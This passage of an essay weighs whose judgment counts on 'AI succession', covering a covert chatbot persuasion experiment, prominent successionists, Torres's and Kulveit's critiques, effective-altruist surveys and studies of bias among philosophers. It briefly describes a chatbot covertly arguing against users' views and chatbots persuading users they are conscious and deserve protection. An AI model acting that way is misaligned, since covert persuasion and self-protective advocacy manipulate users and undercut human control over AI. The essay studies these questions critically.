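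Covert persuasion in everyday use seems much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions of a chatbot. One version took every natural opportunity to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. After eight weeks, it had shifted support by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). Support shifted by 21 points (17 to 25) after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

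The covert version had few chances to persuade, and 40% of its users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, so some of the 21 points may have faded. The experiment also concerned an economic policy that few Americans feel strongly about. It does not show what decades of contact with AI would do to people's attachment to humanity.

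The open conversations made supporters of basic income less favourable and opponents more favourable, depending on which side the chatbot took. A shift of opinion after such a conversation is therefore poor evidence about which side is right. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction matters for whether people have changed their minds freely, but even honest reasons can mislead someone who hears only one side.

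### Which later approval could count

Later approval is better evidence when the thing being judged has not changed the people who approve of it. Most Americans who accept IVF have never used it, and although its early critics worried that the children would be unhealthy, the children turned out healthy. The condemnation of eugenic sterilisation is sound for a similar reason, since it rests largely on harm to people who never consented and could say so.

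Many enhancements could meet a version of this standard. Researchers could give volunteers a brain implant, switch it off for several months, and ask their opinion of it both while it was on and while it was off. Volunteers who wanted it back while it was off would provide much better evidence than those who praised it only while it was on. Their families could say whether they had become kinder or more distant. None of this would be possible with an enhancement that permanently changed what people cared about.

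People who live alongside digital minds could also learn things that today's respondents do not know, such as whether the minds keep promises or seem to suffer. Their opinion would deserve more weight than a poll taken now if most of them came to welcome AI successors after hearing both sides, while they could still refuse without losing their livelihoods. It would deserve much less weight if they had depended on AI since childhood and AI systems had supplied most of the arguments.

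If AI successors completely replaced humanity, anyone who might have missed the human future would be gone, and only the successors could approve of the change. They might reliably report whether their own lives were happy, provided that their makers had not trained them to say they were. But they would have no experience of the human future they had displaced.

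## Whether supporters of AI succession judge better than the public

A few people have thought about AI successors for years and welcome them. They might be better judges of the question than the public if most of the public has barely considered it. But they have no track record to check, so whether they deserve more trust depends on what they know and how they formed their view.

### Who the supporters are

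The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early case for succession in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes Moravec as explaining that he was less alarmed than many people because he regarded future machines as our progeny. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who gave a talk called "AI Succession" in 2023, also compares AIs to children, whom parents guide but do not control. But most people who would be replaced will have had no part in raising an AI.

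Larry Page called Elon Musk a speciesist in 2015, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Musk retold the story in a December 2026 interview, which appears in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He says he told Page at a birthday party that they had to make sure humans still existed in the future, and not only machine consciousness. When Page objected that he was favouring his own species, Musk asked which team Page was on. Bernard Williams asked almost the same question about the benevolent aliens. Musk says the exchange led him to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

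The physicist Guillaume Verdon started effective accelerationism in 2022. Its supporters want people to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, and Verdon has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Some well-known investors have praised it, but a person can want faster AI without wanting humans to die out. When Sam Altman told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me", he was probably joking about speed.

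Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, held symposia in 2025 on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Sigal Samuel attended the New York symposium that September for Vox. Guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella suggested that humanity may not be the best carrier of consciousness, and that AI might spread it much further. Afterwards, a researcher from a large AI company told Samuel that he could accept human extinction, because AIs trained on human text would in some sense carry on the human spirit. A biologist preferred merging with AI, though he expected only a select group of people to make it through the transition.

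The Wall Street Journal brought such views to a wider audience in an October 2025 essay. They attracted far more attention a year later, when Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) Torres (2026) collected the reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, including that of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines.

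Musk had already used the phrase in August 2014, according to Arena's *The Silicon Man*, when he hoped humanity was not just a bootloader but feared this was increasingly probable. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) describes the October post as recasting that warning. But in the December interview, Musk said humans should not bow out, and that his favourite future was that of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent AIs look after people and help them flourish. He also said humans should remain as a backstop because nobody knows how robust digital intelligence is. That reason would no longer apply if the machines proved robust, but his other remarks make it hard to count him as a successionist.

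### Torres's objection to the label

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks the label "AI successionism" misleads people even when journalists apply it correctly. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject succession by AI but still want posthumans to take over from our species. They hope to become those posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. On this account, both camps want something other than biological humans to inherit the future.

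Torres gives several examples. Altman has argued that people will have to merge with machines to survive, and he signed up with a company that hopes to digitise customers' brains after death. Dario Amodei has written that mind uploads might one day help humanity overcome its physical limits, but warned that they carry risks. Eliezer Yudkowsky once wondered whether humans are "too sad in some ways" to keep around.

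The people in these examples do not all want the same thing. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out, and bases the argument instead on a prediction that posthumans would not keep useless humans who used up resources. Even if that prediction is right, a person can want to build something without wanting the harm it causes, as with a motorway and its accidents. The prediction is also uncertain, since Shulman and Bostrom calculated that a tiny share of an advanced civilisation's resources could support humans very comfortably.

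The objection does show that we cannot count both camps as supporters of replacement by AI. An engineer who hopes to upload himself might be horrified by a civilisation of unrelated machines. He also expects to live in the future he recommends, which gives him a personal reason to think well of it. But the public may see little difference between the camps, since Americans in the AIMS survey were about as willing to ban AI-enhanced humans as sentient AI.

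### People who already know the arguments

Torres strongly doubts the prediction that the public will support a posthuman future once it understands what that future offers, and says that practically none of the world's 8.3 billion people want digital beings to take over. This claim is too strong, given that 41% of young American voters in one poll would give an AI authority over most public policy. But Torres may still be right that more information would not persuade most people.

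Surveys of effective altruists give some idea of what informed people think. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and its members have probably discussed digital minds more than most people. One question in the movement's survey is whether "most expected value in the future comes from digital minds' experiences", or those of other nonbiological beings. Elsey and Moss, in *EA Survey*, reported the results from late 2022, when the question first appeared. A member of the survey team gave later figures in a comment on Barnett's *A reflection on the posts I have written in the last few months*.

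| Group | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents, 2022 | 27% | 43% |
| All respondents, later survey | 22% | 47% |
| Most highly engaged, later survey | 33% | 34% |
| Those rating AI risk a top priority, later survey | 37% | 30% |

The later figures probably come from the 2024 survey, which also included the question, but they are hard to reconcile with the published results. Pedersen and Moss found in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* that average agreement rose by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale between 2022 and 2024. Both could be correct if many people moved from strong to mild disagreement, or the comment may have used preliminary data. Either way, more respondents disagreed than agreed.

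People can also agree with the statement without wanting AI to replace humanity. Someone who gives a digital civilisation only a 5% chance, but thinks it would contain a thousand times as much happiness as a human one, should agree that most expected value lies there. She might still want humans to share that future. People who rate AI risk a top priority lean towards agreement, yet many of them are presumably trying to stop AI from taking over.

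The most engaged members of the movement agree most often about digital minds. This may be because people value digital minds more as they learn more, but engaged members also spend more time with others who agree, and people who find such ideas absurd may drift away from the movement. Elsey and Moss also found that respondents who agreed about digital minds tended to be more neutral about risk and more comfortable with projects that would probably fail but might do great good. The answers therefore partly reflect how people treat small probabilities rather than what they know about minds.

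No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether they would welcome succession. Dreksler and colleagues found that they were much less likely than the public to rule out building AI with subjective experience, but someone can accept building such a system without wanting to hand civilisation over to it. Experts who made forecasts about digital minds in 2025 tended to expect that a moratorium on creating them would be good. An anonymous survey would be useful because people may hide their support for succession. The organisers of the New York symposium considered that view so taboo that they let Samuel name only the keynote speakers.

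The symposium is poor evidence of what informed people think, because guests needed an invitation. Faggella told one dissenting speaker that he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him. If there were 100,000 AI researchers in the world and only one in a thousand would accept human extinction for the sake of better AIs, those 100 people would still be enough to fill a lecture room with clever and well-informed supporters, even if the view were false.

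### Why the idea might spread among people who build AI

Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, proposes an explanation for why people believe in successionism that would work even if the view were false. He starts with the conflict felt by people who work on making AI more powerful despite knowing the arguments that it could be catastrophic. They want to think of themselves as good. They may also grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread extinction, and want to be on the winning side of history. And they have learned from the past few centuries that technology usually makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with the warnings.

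A belief that eases this conflict will tend to spread, whether or not it is true. If AI is humanity's rightful heir, the engineers building it are heroes, the future will be good and nobody needs to grieve. Kulveit thinks people assemble such a belief from existing ideas, such as Moravec's mind children, the campaign against speciesism and the claim that progress is inevitable. He expects the pressure to adopt it to be strongest among those closest to building advanced AI, and to grow as that technology gets nearer.

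He acknowledges that successionism is only one way to ease the conflict, and a less common one. Engineers can also tell themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible people to build the technology first. The conflict may therefore explain why AI companies have more successionists than other workplaces, if they do, but not why one engineer becomes a successionist while her colleague decides that the risk is low.

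Researchers could test the explanation by asking applicants to AI companies about succession before they learned whether they had the job, and again two years later. If those hired became more favourable to succession than those turned down, working on AI would probably be part of the cause. If both groups started out equally favourable and stayed that way, AI companies would simply be attracting people who already held the view.

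Even a successful test would not show that successionism is false. A tobacco company scientist's salary is a reason not to take his word that smoking is harmless, but other scientists still have to look at his data. Shiller's argument for replacement rests on premises that anyone can examine, and they are no weaker because some of the people who repeat them want to feel better about their work. Kulveit believes successionism is false and dangerous, but says that his explanation does not address whether it is true.

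A commenter on Kulveit's essay objected that one could write much the same essay about AI safety, because people who warn about AI also get to be heroes and have friendships and careers that depend on taking the danger seriously. The commenter thought it bad form to explain why opponents hold their views before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about how pessimism about AI spreads, and accepted that he could have used several examples.

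Kulveit's separate objections to the view itself are more useful for judging it, because they could be correct even if every successionist had reached the view by careful thought. One is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as though they had shown that the forms likely to happen soon would be good. Another is that humanity is still far from as wise as it could be, so if a handover is ever right, wiser people should decide on it later.

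He also notes that AI systems can spread these ideas themselves. A chatbot that persuades its user that it is conscious and deserves protection may get more attention, and users may pass its claims on. Companies counteract this by training their systems to seem harmless. As more people discuss the subject with a few widely used chatbots, their opinions will become less independent, whichever side the chatbots' answers support.

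### The same argument against the public

Barnett thinks the public's side rests on bias. In his view, people who make preserving the human species the main goal of AI policy probably favour humans automatically and are unduly suspicious of AIs' potential value. Evolution could easily produce such a tendency, because ancestors who cared for their children and their group left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not humans had any special value. Most people also have an obvious interest in not losing their jobs, political power or lives to machines.

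This explanation has the same limits as Kulveit's. It gives a reason to discount people's confidence that humans matter more, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. On Bernard Williams's view, it may not even give a reason to discount that confidence. If loyalty is itself a reason to favor humans, it remains one after we explain where it came from. A mother can learn why evolution gave her such strong feelings for her son and still be right to save him first.

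Evolutionary explanations could also undermine the case for succession. Evolution explains why we find pain terrible and pleasure good. If we had to discard every value that evolution can explain, we would have to give up the belief that happiness is good, which is the main reason for wanting a galaxy of happy digital minds.

The philosophers Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have argued that impartial benevolence escapes the problem. Evolution would hardly favour concern for complete strangers, so they think our belief in impartial benevolence is more likely to come from reason. But the belief could instead have spread through culture, whether or not it is true, because a movement that welcomes everyone can recruit more members than one that welcomes only a single tribe. And even if reason does support impartiality, we can't infer from that whether a particular machine is conscious.

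Self-interest is easier to assess because it distorts only some answers. A woman who dreads being replaced can still report that dread reliably, but it could mislead her about whether the successors would be happy. An engineer with shares in an AI company has the opposite interest, and may underestimate both the harm to her and the chance that his machines will feel nothing.

Bias weakens evidence but doesn't necessarily make it worthless. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people at AI companies believe replacement would be good because the belief comforts them, whether or not it is true. The other 80 follow the arguments, and 30% of them accept the belief if it is true but only 10% if it is false. Suppose also that 70 of every 100 members of the public believe replacement would be bad out of loyalty alone. Of the other 30, 80% believe this if it is true and 40% if it is false.

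| Group and belief | Believers per 100 if true | Believers per 100 if false | Likelihood ratio | Ratio without the biased members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company staff: replacement would be good | 20 + 24 = 44 | 20 + 8 = 28 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Public: replacement would be bad | 70 + 24 = 94 | 70 + 12 = 82 | 1.1 | 2 |

These ratios apply to the opinion of one person picked at random. Different invented numbers would favor the public, so anyone who wants to dismiss one side has to estimate how many of its members are biased and how well the rest judge. A plausible story about where that side's belief came from isn't enough, because there is one for each side.

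### Whether expertise protects against bias

In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether moral philosophers, who might seem best able to set their biases aside, resist an influence that should not matter, the order in which they read a pair of cases. In one pair, a runaway rail vehicle is about to kill five people. You can save them by switching it to a track where it will kill one person, or by pushing someone into its path. People who read about the pushing first were more likely to judge the two actions morally alike.

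The order in which the cases were presented affected philosophers about as much as it affected other academics and people outside universities. It also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. If they had been applying settled principles to the cases, the order should not have changed which principles they endorsed.

In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. The delay did not reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issues or had held a stable opinion beforehand.

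The same thing could easily happen with succession. A philosopher may look more kindly on artificial heirs after considering a couple happily leaving their house to an adopted child than after considering colonists replacing an indigenous people. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, and the earlier studies used only a few kinds of case, so the effect could be larger or smaller.

Philosophers can be swayed by order effects as easily as other people and still be right more often. They are also trained to notice when an argument changes the meaning of a word halfway through or relies on an undefended premise. This skill helps other people most when a philosopher explains the mistake, because they can then see it for themselves instead of trusting the philosopher's feeling about whether a world without humans would be good.

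### How much weight each side's opinion deserves

Technical knowledge helps with some parts of the question. An AI researcher may know better than a nurse how a system stores memories, whether its reports about itself are reliable, and how likely its builders are to lose control of it. But when the researcher at Samuel's symposium said he was content for the human spirit to survive in AIs trained on human text, he was judging what is worth preserving, and knowing how developers train AIs does not make him a better judge of that than the nurse.

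Opinions that go against a person's interests or loyalties deserve more attention, for the same reason that complaints about the pill were more informative than praise. If an engineer gives up a large salary because she thinks the AI successors her company is building would be a disaster, her opinion is better evidence than that of a colleague who stays and calls them our children. Support for succession is also better evidence when it comes from a man who loves his family and owns no shares in AI than when it comes from a founder who stands to become rich by pursuing it.

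Sincere supporters of AI succession would still have to explain their reasons, since they could be wrong about what machines feel. Without those reasons, the support of a few hundred technologists is very weak evidence that succession would be good. The public's opposition is not much better evidence that it would be bad, though it is a better guide than the technologists' opinions to how much living people would mind being replaced.
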